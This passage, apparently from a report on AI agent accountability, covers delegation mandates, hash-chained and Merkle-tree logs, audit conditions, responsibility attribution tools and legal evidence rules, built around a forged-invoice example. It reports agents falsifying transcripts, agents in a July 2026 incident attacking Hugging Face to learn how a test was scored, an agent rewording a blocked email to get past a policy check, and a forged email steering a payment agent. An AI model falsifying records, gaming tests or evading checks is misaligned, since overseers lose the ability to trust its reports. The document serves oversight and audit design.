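Approving one exact payment, as suggested earlier, also produces better evidence. A signature on "pay €50,000 to the account ending 7731" shows that the manager had a chance to check the amount and the account, while one on "pay this month's supplier invoices" doesn't. EU payment rules already require the customer's approval code for an online payment to be specific to one amount and one payee.

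Signed payment mandates extend the idea to agents. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, a shopper who is present signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. A shopper who won't be present signs a mandate that sets conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent buys when it finds a match. South and colleagues had earlier made a related suggestion for an agent that books flights. The user would authorise the agent at a booking service that stores their credit card securely and enforces a spending limit, instead of putting the card number in the agent's prompt.

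A mandate signed in advance is convenient, but it leaves more for the agent to get wrong. Even a mandate for one exact payment wouldn't have protected a manager who believed the forged invoice. The payment system should display the payment details itself and warn that the account number is new, so the manager doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

### Three entries about a forged invoice

The token shows what the manager allowed. The company also needs a record of what the agent then did, and outsiders need a reason to believe that record. A tamper-evident log gives them a reason by making later changes detectable.

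The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. A hash changes if anyone alters the data it was calculated from, as in remote attestation. The hash of entry *n* is *hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, *entryₙ*), where H is the hash function. The table shows a chain for the original version of the invoice case, in which nothing stopped the payment. Its hashes are invented and have four characters, while real ones usually have 64.

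| Entry | What happened | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email arrives with an invoice for €50,000 and a new account number | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent requests €50,000; nobody approves it | 7c1e | b3f0 |
| 3 | Bank confirms the payment | b3f0 | 92da |

After the loss, someone at the company changes entry 2 to read "approved by the accounts clerk". The hash of entry 2 is now 4e68, but entry 3 still contains b3f0. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will see that they don't match.

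The culprit can repair this by putting 4e68 into entry 3, which changes the hash of entry 3 from 92da to, say, d517. The chain is consistent again, and it falsely implicates the clerk. The only remaining evidence of the change is that the latest hash used to be 92da. The company's auditor can prove that someone altered the log if the auditor wrote down that hash on the day of the payment, but nobody can prove it if only the company ever had the hash. A longer log gives no more protection, because a computer could rebuild a chain of a million entries in seconds.

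Deleting entries from the end of a chain is even easier. After entry 3 is deleted, the first two entries are still consistent, and only someone who knows the latest hash or the number of entries would notice the deletion.

### Proving one entry among a million

A hash chain is awkward to use in a dispute. To connect an early entry to the latest hash, the auditor needs every entry in between, including thousands about other suppliers. If the invoice agent creates three entries per payment, the log will reach a million entries in just under three years.

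A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, A, B, C and D, a program hashes each entry, then combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another. It then combines those two into a single hash called the root. To prove that B is in the log, the company gives the auditor B, the hash of A, and the combined hash of C and D. The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with the known one.

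Proving that an entry is in the log takes two hashes for a log of four entries, and each further hash doubles the number of entries the proof can cover. Twenty hashes, at 32 bytes each, cover just over a million entries in 640 bytes. Zhang measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, in the same order, with new entries only at the end.

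The auditor still has to know the genuine root, so companies can regularly send it to outside witnesses, such as an auditor, a bank or a public log. The root alone reveals nothing about the payments. Witnesses can also compare the roots they received to check whether the company has shown one version of its history to a regulator and another to a supplier. The logs that web browsers use to detect fraudulent website certificates already rely on Merkle trees.

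The more often the company sends the root, the fewer payments it could secretly change before the next one goes out. If it sends the root once a day, it could change up to 480. If it sends it hourly over an eight-hour day, it could change about 60.

### The right to history

Zhang applies these methods to agents that people run on their own computers, where no company keeps a log for them. Zhang argues that people have a right to a complete, verifiable record of everything an agent does on their hardware. In the program PunkGo, a small trusted component sits between the agent and the computer. It rejects actions outside the agent's permissions and records the rest in a Merkle tree. Each action that changes something uses part of the agent's budget, which discourages the agent from repeatedly asking for approval until the user gives in. In Zhang's own tests, the component took less than 1.3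 milliseconds for a typical action and handled about 400 actions a second.

PunkGo is designed to protect the record from the agent, but can't protect it from the computer's owner. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine could stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. The design allows for comparing roots with outsiders, but the program doesn't do this yet. The record could help a user find out why an agent deleted some photographs, but it would be much less convincing to a bank if the user claimed that the agent had made a payment without permission.

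### Actions nobody recorded and entries that were never true

Hashes and witnesses protect entries only after someone has written them. If the agent has a refund tool that bypasses the payment system, the refunds won't appear in the log, yet the log will pass every check. The best way to find such gaps is to compare the log with a record that someone else keeps. A payment that appears on the bank statement but not in the log must have taken a route the company isn't monitoring. Other actions, such as reading a confidential file, may leave no outside record.

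An entry can also be false from the start. If the agent writes "supplier confirmed the new account by phone", the chain will preserve that sentence whether or not anybody made a call. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that investigators of the July 2026 OpenAI incident found that some agent transcripts were falsified. Something outside the agent's reach should therefore write the record.

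At the invoice company, the mail server can record which emails arrived, and the payment system can record requests and responses. The agent's own notes may still help an investigator if the log labels them as the agent's account.

### Five conditions for an audit

A trustworthy log can still be useless if it omits what an auditor needs. In *Auditable Agents* (April 2026), Nian and colleagues argue that an audit should produce a verdict with five parts: the action, its context, whether it followed the policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the record.

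| Condition | Auditor's question | What the invoice record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The amount, account number and bank's response, as well as the fact that a payment took place |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Earlier attempts, refusals, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Every detail that the rules mention |
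| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the finance manager to the agent and the tool it used |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

Lifecycle coverage, which means recording earlier attempts as well as the final action, is easy to overlook. In Nian and colleagues' example of the agent that sends a confidential email, an auditor who sees only the final message in the log can't tell that a policy check blocked an earlier version and that the agent then reworded it and tried again. Similarly, an auditor would judge the invoice agent's payment of €4,900 differently knowing that the system had refused a request for €50,000 to the same account a minute earlier.

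Checking an agent's record against a policy can show that the agent complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record is insufficient to decide. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve any payment above €5,000, but the log has no field for the approver. Nobody can then tell from the record whether the €50,000 payment complied. Nian and colleagues prove that if a record omits a field that a policy needs, no number of other entries can settle whether the agent complied. The company should therefore list its rules before it designs the log, then check that the log captures every fact those rules depend on.

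An auditor should report undecidable cases separately, because counting them as compliant would reward a company for keeping poor records. Nian and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of policies that an auditor can check against the record, though a high share may be misleading. A company with 19 checkable policies out of 20 scores 95%, even if the remaining policy covers large payments.

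They rank the integrity of evidence from records with no protection, through append-only records and hash chains, to signed records. A company that holds the signing key could still rebuild the log and sign the new version, so its signed records also need an outside witness.

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows from their definition of accountability as the ability to establish compliance and responsibility from the record. In Bovens's broader sense, a company that kept no log could still be held accountable, because a regulator could question it and penalise it for not keeping one, though the company would have little to defend itself with.

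### How practical such records are

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results that cover what happens before an agent starts work, while it runs, and after something goes wrong.

Software can scan an agent's code for weaknesses before deployment. A scanner run on six well-known open-source projects reported 617 suspected security flaws and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The scanner placed only 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence tier. These counts don't directly measure how auditable the projects are, but Nian and colleagues plausibly argue that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

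While an agent runs, a checkpoint can examine each tool call and write a signed, hash-chained record of it. In tests, one such program, Aegis, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users are unlikely to notice the delay.

Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the invoice company would have about 120 false alarms a month. Stopping all 48 attacks doesn't show that Aegis would stop every attack. Even if the 48 were a random sample, which they weren't, a program that missed 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping them all.

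After a failure, investigators may have only the agents' final text, because copying it into a report or email removes the information about who wrote what. Nian and colleagues tested a method that slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words to leave a statistical pattern. Someone with the right key can later use the pattern to identify which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, its rate of correct attribution was only 22% to 24%, compared with about 4% at most for competing methods.

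That is too low to blame a particular agent with any confidence. The method also works only if someone set it up before the failure. It can identify who wrote a text, but it can't show who approved a payment or whether an agent followed a policy, and it can't repair a record that someone has altered.

The team acknowledges that its own members developed the tools behind all three sets of results. It didn't carry out a complete audit of a real system or study commercial agents. Still, the low overhead of recording is believable, because hashing and signing a short entry takes very little computing. Making every action go through the checkpoint is harder.

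They also propose an "Auditability Card" for developers to fill in, with a question for each condition and one about what happens when logs are missing. The invoice company could send these questions to its agent vendor before signing a contract. The vendor has to build an agent that can produce the necessary records, while the company has to turn on logging and protect the records. If agents from several vendors work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should make sure the agents' records fit together.

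### Receipts that explain a decision

An ordinary log might show that the payment system allowed a payment, but not why. In AgentBound, each decision produces a signed receipt that identifies the exact rules behind it. Kaul and colleagues combine rules from three sources: the delegation token, the owner's policies and a description of the action from the website or service that will carry it out. If these give different answers, the strictest one applies. In their example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. Its token permits this, but version 3 of the owner's policies requires a review, so the receipt records that a person must approve the launch.

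The agent signs the receipt first. AgentBound then adds a second signature that covers the decision and the agent's signature, so nobody can later change either without detection. An auditor can fetch the rule versions listed in the receipt and rerun them on the recorded action, without running the language model again.

A receipt for the €50,000 payment could show whether the company had a rule about large payments on that day or added one after the loss. The company would have to keep its old rules and public keys for as long as it keeps the receipts.

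If the company runs both the agent and AgentBound, it controls both keys and could produce a false receipt with two valid signatures. A countersignature from the bank would be stronger evidence because the bank is independent of the company. Kaul and colleagues assume that the keys and the enforcement service remain secure, and that agents can't bypass the service. They have described how they plan to test AgentBound but have not yet published any results.

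### Keeping enough without keeping everything

Every improvement so far makes the company record more, and much of that information is about people. The emails in the invoice agent's inbox contain names, phone numbers and bank details, and sometimes mention that a supplier is late because someone is ill. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. In many cases, people can also ask a company to erase their data. A log that nobody can alter without detection seems to conflict with these rules. Nian and colleagues recognise the problem but don't offer a solution.

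The company can reduce the conflict by keeping personal details out of the chain. It would store each email separately with a long random value, and put only a hash of the two combined in the log. An auditor could then confirm that a stored email is the one the agent received, and the company could later delete the email and the random value without breaking the chain. If the company left out the random value, or kept it after deleting the email, someone could guess a short piece of text, such as an account number, and confirm the guess by comparing hashes. The hash may still count as personal data while the company can link it to a person, so this method reduces the company's legal duties but doesn't remove them.

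Once an email is deleted, the company can show from the log that it arrived at 9.14, but not what it said. The company can't then tell whether the invoice contained a new account number, for example, unless it recorded that fact separately. It makes sense to keep the few facts that the rules depend on after the full text is deleted.

Tokens raise similar questions. Flanagan asks what identifying an agent reveals about the person it acts for. A supplier's website needs to check that the invoice agent has the company's permission, but it doesn't need the finance manager's name. South and colleagues describe credentials that let an agent disclose only the facts a particular service requires. The company could give the supplier a reference number and keep the link to the manager in its own records, where an auditor or court could ask for it. The company's log should also store each token's reference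 number rather than the token itself, because anyone who can read the log might otherwise be able to use the token.

The company should keep its payment records for longer than the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act, because it may not discover a forged invoice until the real supplier complains or an auditor reviews the year's accounts. It might keep full emails for 12 months, and the amounts, account numbers, approvals and receipts for as long as it keeps its accounts. If it discovers a fraud or expects a lawsuit, it should immediately suspend automatic deletion of the relevant records, including those its agent vendor holds.

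## Working out responsibility after a harm and presenting the evidence

When the company discovers that it has paid €50,000 to a forger, its staff should stop the agent and ask the bank to recall the money. They should copy everything before they change anything, because repairing the agent can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

### From the loss to the rule in force

The agent itself is the evidence that investigators can most easily lose. If the vendor replaces the language model next month, nobody will be able to test how the old one responds to the forged email. The company should ask the vendor in writing to keep the exact model version, its settings and the vendor's own logs. It should also give its auditor the latest hash from its own log, so that the auditor can detect later changes. Finally, it should keep a list of who copied each file and when.

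Investigators can then rebuild the sequence of events, but they should treat timestamps with care. Suppose the mail server recorded the forged email's arrival at 9.14, but the bank recorded the payment leaving at 9.13. One of the clocks is probably wrong. If the bank's confirmation includes the number of the agent's request, and the request includes the number of the email, the order is clear regardless of the timestamps.

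The sequence should include the exact text the model received. The software around a model sometimes shortens a long input to make it fit, so an instruction can be in the company's settings without reaching the model. If that happened to the €5,000 instruction, the agent didn't disregard the limit, and whoever wrote the software has to explain why it dropped the instruction.

Investigators next establish which rules applied that day, using dated versions rather than people's memories. The company's €5,000 rule was only in the prompt, and its written payments policy may say something else. If the two differ, the investigators should report that, because it may explain why nobody built a cap.

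### When no single act made the difference

Investigators usually test whether something caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works for the forged email, because the company would not have paid without that email. But the test gives the wrong answer in some common situations.

Suppose the payment system releases a large payment when either of two checking agents approves it, and both approve the forged invoice. Under the but-for test, neither agent caused the loss, because the other's approval would still have released the money. But the company would have kept its money if both had refused.

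Now suppose two agents read the same inbox. One requests the payment at 9.15. The other requests the same payment at 9.16, and the payment system rejects it as a duplicate. The 9.15 request caused the loss, yet it fails the but-for test, because without it the 9.16 request would have gone through and caused the same loss. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

Failures to act are easy to miss. If a clerk should have phoned the supplier about the new account number and didn't, the log has no entry for the missing call. Someone who searches the log for a bad step will find the agent's request and may stop there.

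### Asking software to name the culprit

Much of the research on automated investigation still tries to identify a single responsible agent. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each record, experts chose one responsible agent and one decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. In 2025, the best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

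Newer methods first map which steps in the record used which earlier results, then trace the error back through that map. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) both take this approach. *DeFA* also uses a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers planted one error in each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the error caused a failure.

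| Source of result | Records tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | Who&When, systems that software designed | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | Who&When, a system that people designed | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When, all 184 records | 72.3% | 52.7% |
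| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When Pro, text records | 85.4% | 80.3% |

This is rapid progress, but the best method on the full original benchmark still picks the wrong step nearly half the time. The higher scores on Who&When Pro come from records with one planted error, while a real incident may have several. On the system that people designed, which is probably closer to what a company would run, the tool found the right step in fewer than a third of cases.

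A tool can also identify the right agent but the wrong step, and an accusation based on that error would be unlikely to survive cross-examination. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), one language model identified the right agent in 59.8% of the harder records but the right step in only 6.9%.

People find the task hard too. The three experts who labeled the 184 records in Who&When spent about 84 hours on them and were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes the idea that each failure has one correct culprit and proposes a benchmark that accepts several explanations.

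### How Audita builds a case

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose collecting better evidence before anything goes wrong, and afterwards grading every cause instead of choosing one. They designed the method for factories where AI systems direct robots, but it also suits payments.

Every message between agents has five parts. If a checking agent approved the forged invoice, its message would contain:

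- its author, the checking agent
- the command, "release payment 8812"
- citations of the messages it acted on, here the invoice agent's request and the email
- the effect it is meant to have, €50,000 leaving the account
- a signature that covers everything else

Unusually, the checking agent cites the request, which records that it acted because of that request, so investigators don't have to infer the connection from the timing. Audita rejects commands that cite nothing.

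After a harm, Audita first discards every command whose intended effect never happened. This handles pre-emption by excluding the duplicate request at 9.16, which moved no money. Audita then searches for the smallest sets of events whose removal would have prevented the harm. It reruns the incident without those events and reports them as causes only if the harm no longer occurs. A message that someone had a duty to send but didn't counts as an event, so the missing phone call can be a cause if the company had registered the duty to make it.

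### One half each

Audita gives each cause a degree of responsibility, ρ = 1/(|*X*| + |*W*|), based on a measure that Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004. |*X*| is the number of events that investigators imagine changing, and |*W*| is the number of other events that they must hold exactly as they were for the change to make a difference.

For the two checking agents, A and B, the calculation goes as follows:

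1. Remove A's approval. B's approval still releases the payment, so A's approval alone is not a complete cause.
2. Remove B's approval instead. A's approval still releases the payment.
3. Remove both. The payment stays on hold, and no smaller change achieves this, so *X* contains both approvals and |*X*| = 2.
4. Nothing else needs to be held fixed, so |*W*| = 0.
5. Each approval has a degree of responsibility of 1/(2 + 0) = ½.

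These degrees need not add up to 1. If the payment system had required both approvals, removing either one would have stopped the payment, so each would have a degree of 1 and the total would be 2. The same is true of voting. If a candidate wins 11–0, six voters would have to switch to change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six voters has a degree of 1.

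### What Audita's tests show

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of agents that solved school maths problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. In 95% to 98% of the failures, both a solver and the aggregator were responsible, because the aggregator could have kept the solver's mistake from affecting the result by doing its duty. A method that names only the solver would miss the aggregator's responsibility. The labels in Who&When may also leave out responsible agents. In 58.7% of its records, Du and Chen found an agent with a checking or coordinating role that stayed silent through the decisive error and wasn't labelled as the culprit.

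Du and Chen then measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones. A language model acting as a judge had an average error of 0.589, against 0.159 for the version of Audita that works without knowing the right answers. But Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit, had an error of only 0.223. The "correct" grades also come from the theory of responsibility that Audita uses, so the scores measure how accurately Audita applies that theory, not whether the theory is right.

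Another test is more useful to someone choosing a method. Du and Chen simulated 300 robot accidents in which nobody was at fault. Audita blamed nobody, but the language-model judges blamed someone every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". A company that asks a chatbot who caused a loss should therefore expect it to name someone even when nobody is at fault.

Du and Chen haven't yet tried Audita on physical robots or a company's working systems. On Who&When, whose records nobody can rerun, a reduced version named the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary judges. The full search's running time roughly doubles with each additional possible cause, from about a second for eight causes to about a minute for 14.

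### If an assumption fails

Audita's guarantees depend on rerunning the incident exactly. Most companies can't do this, because their agents use a model on someone else's servers that may answer the same text differently each time. They have to compare many reruns instead. Suppose the forged email included the sentence "The finance director has already approved this". The agent pays in 71 of 100 reruns with the sentence and 2 of 100 without it, a difference of 69 percentage points. Du and Chen's method allows about 30 points for chance at 95% confidence, so the company could say that the sentence raised the risk of payment by at least 39 points. With a thousand reruns of each version, the allowance would fall to about 9 points. Either way, the company learns how the sentence affects the risk in general, but can't be certain what happened on the day.

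Another assumption is that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. If one agent leaves a note in a shared file and another acts on it, the record doesn't show the connection. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible. Audita still didn't blame anyone wrongly in 1,200 simulations, but it could no longer fully clear anyone.

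The third assumption is that nobody steals a signing key. A thief with the clerk's key could approve a payment, and Audita would attribute the approval to the clerk.

An insider with a genuine key can, for example, program an agent to misbehave only when an innocent agent sends a routine message. The innocent message is then a cause of the harm. Du and Chen made an innocent party a full cause in all 600 of their simulated attacks. Audita never classified that party as culpable, because it does so only when a party's own conduct breaches a duty.

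### Why a cause is not a verdict

Audita separates causes from culpability by reporting four findings from negligence law: duty (what someone was supposed to do), breach (a failure to do it), causation (whether the failure made a difference), and harm (the damage). The innocent agent in the attack was a cause of the harm but breached no duty. A clerk who skips the phone call for an invoice that turns out to be genuine breaches a duty without causing harm.

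Who is found culpable depends heavily on which duties somebody wrote down. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding changed in 69.8% of incidents. A company that registers many duties for its clerks and few for its managers will mostly find clerks at fault. Du and Chen also prove that, if agents can make honest mistakes while following the rules, no standard based on the record alone can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every harmful error.

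Du and Chen present their findings as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, not as a division of legal liability. The law sometimes makes people pay when they did nothing wrong, and sometimes excuses them because nobody could have foreseen the harm. In many legal systems, a person harmed by two wrongdoers can recover everything from either one, so a wrongdoer whose degree of responsibility is ½ may have to pay all the damages. Moral blame depends on what people knew and could control, as Matthias argued, and a record of messages shows only part of that.

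Courts will find it harder to assign responsibility when agents from several companies work together. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, notes that one agent may choose others while it works, in which case no person selected the combination that caused the harm. Without a record of what passed between the agents, a court has no basis for dividing fault. She proposes mandatory logs of every handoff and identities that link each agent to its developer. She also wants legislators to decide how liability is divided, for example by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. This presumption would give injured people someone to sue, but it could be unfair to a developer whose agent passed on a correct instruction.

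### The forged invoice, party by party

In the original invoice case, the forged email, the agent's request and the missing cap were all necessary for the loss. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, which doesn't help the company decide who should answer for what. The four findings are more informative. The harm in every row of the table is €50,000, less anything the bank recovers.

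| Party | Duty | Breach | Would keeping the duty have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Not to deceive the company | Yes | Yes |
| Company, through its agent | Pass invoices over €5,000 to the finance team | Yes, if the instruction reached the model | Only if the finance team had spotted the forgery |
| Engineer | Build the limits that the design required | Only if the design required a cap | Yes, if the cap refused the payment outright |
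| Finance manager | Know the agent's limits and have them corrected | Only if the manager had the information and the power to act | Probably |
| Senior management | Give the agent's owner that information and power | Yes, if the manager lacked either | Probably |
| Agent vendor | Keep its promises about the product | Depends on the contract | Depends on what it promised |

The second row depends more on the finance team's skill than on anything the agent did. If tests show that the team refuses 90% of large forgeries, passing the invoice to the team would very probably have saved the €50,000. If the team refuses only 13.6%, the company would probably have lost the money anyway. Civil courts commonly ask whether something is more likely than not, so the test result could decide this point.

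A company is also most tempted to choose the convenient answer for the "only if" entries. The investigators should therefore include someone who doesn't report to the finance manager or senior management, and give each party a chance to correct the facts before the report is final.

### Horizon and the computer that was presumed right

Even a careful report is of little use to people who can't check the records behind it. In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. In 2019, a High Court judge found that Horizon's faults could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff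 could alter branch accounts remotely.

English law had recently made such prosecutions easier. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that prosecutors once had to show that a computer was working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. Since 2000, courts have instead presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had itself argued for the change.

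In theory, a subpostmaster could rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of Horizon's faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for information about problems with Horizon.

People disagree about how much the presumption was to blame. New Law Journal reports the ministry's view that the injustices resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Those failures were clearly central, and the Court of Appeal relied on them when it quashed 39 convictions in 2021. But the presumption also gave the Post Office, which didn't have to prove that Horizon worked, little reason to examine the system. Removing the presumption without giving defendants access to the system would solve only part of the problem.

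Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024, but reform of the presumption has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence between January and April 2025, and in September 2026 it was still promising on its website to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Under her proposal, courts would have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the proposal after discussions with the minister. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He also noted that France, Germany and India require more proof of reliability, and that their criminal courts still function.

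Those rules have changed since, but apparently not on this point. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect in October, leave the parts on disclosure, expert evidence and hearsay unchanged. Parallel Parliament also records that Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how people harmed by a computer's mistake can make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence, a question that is still open.

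The invoice company could easily put its clerk in this position. If it dismisses the clerk because the log shows an approval, the clerk should be able to see the log, the evidence that nobody changed it, and the company's list of known faults. The clerk should also be able to have an independent expert test the system.

### When withholding evidence counts against the defendant

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes nearly the opposite approach from the English presumption. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier ones. Liability depends on a defect, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

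The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if it isn't supplied as part of a business. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a model developer could be liable together with an agent vendor. An injured person can then recover the full amount from either.

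Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage, including injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data. A family might have a claim if an agent permanently deleted their photographs, but probably not if it paid their savings to a forger, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The rules on evidence make this easier in several ways:

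- **Disclosure.** Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
- **Withheld evidence.** If the manufacturer doesn't disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Technical complexity.** If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it.

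The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. To do so, it will need good records, including which version of the agent ran, its test results and its known faults.

### When a machine gives the expert opinion

Suppose the invoice company sues its vendor in a US federal court and wants to use an AI tool's report that attributes the harm to the vendor's agent. If an expert witness had reached that conclusion, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require the company to show that, more likely than not, the opinion rests on enough facts and on reliable methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. The company might try to avoid these requirements by submitting the report without an expert.

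Proposed Rule 707, which a committee of the federal courts published for comment in August 2025, would close this gap. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert, that evidence would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 whenever the same evidence from a person would. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. It can't take effect unless the Supreme Court adopts it and Congress allows it to stand.

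Under this rule, a tool that picks the wrong step in nearly half its test cases would be hard to defend. A bank's record that €50,000 left an account at 9.16 is different because it reports an event rather than an opinion about its cause. Lawyers will probably argue about evidence that falls between these two, such as a fraud score or an agent's summary of its own work. The company would do better to use an AI tool to find promising explanations, then have a person confirm them against the original records and testify about that check.

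### Letting outsiders investigate

Investigators who work for the company that caused a harm have a reason to stop early. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, called for independent researchers to lead investigations into the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* describes the proposal. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

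METR wants investigators to establish what happened, which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together. They should then find out why, including whether training had rewarded similar behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. To do this, METR says, outsiders need to be able to:

- run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
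- read complete transcripts
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower one. But early accounts can be wrong. The Decoder, for example, reported that the agents were trying to steal test answers, while METR's investigation in August found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. A developer that relied on the early account might have protected the answers better without addressing the actual cause.

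Developers have legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving investigators access, since training data can contain trade secrets and personal information. They can reduce the risk by having investigators work on the developer's own computers under a confidentiality agreement. A bigger weakness is that the developer still decides whether to grant access. OpenAI agreed to work with METR, but another company could refuse, and an investigator who hopes to be invited back may soften the findings.

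The invoice company needs a smaller version of the same access. Its contract with the vendor should let an independent investigator rerun the agent, see the vendor's record of recent changes and question the people who made them. Without these rights, the investigator can check only what happened on the company's side.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

Whoever presents the findings should state each claim separately, with its evidence and any questions that evidence leaves unanswered. A court or regulator can then accept that an agent requested a payment, for example, without also accepting the company's explanation for the request.

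| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The finance manager authorised the agent | A signed delegation token | That the manager personally used the key, or understood the text |
| The agent requested €50,000 | The payment system's log and the bank's matching record | Why the model produced the request |
| Nobody changed the log afterwards | A hash chain, and a copy of the latest hash that an outsider kept | That the entries were true when written, or that the log is complete |
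| The agent had a €5,000 limit | The dated prompt and the text the model received | That anything enforced the limit |
| Staff check large payments properly | A random sample, and a test with forged invoices | That anyone checked this payment properly |
| A sentence in the email led the agent to pay | Reruns with and without the sentence | That it made the difference on the day |
| An approval had a degree of responsibility of ½ | A causal model, confirmed by reruns | That anyone broke a duty, deserves blame or owes half the loss |
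| The vendor's agent was at fault | An AI tool's report, with its error rate | That the tool is right about this case |
| The product was defective | A court's presumption after the manufacturer withheld evidence | What the defect was, or that it caused the damage |
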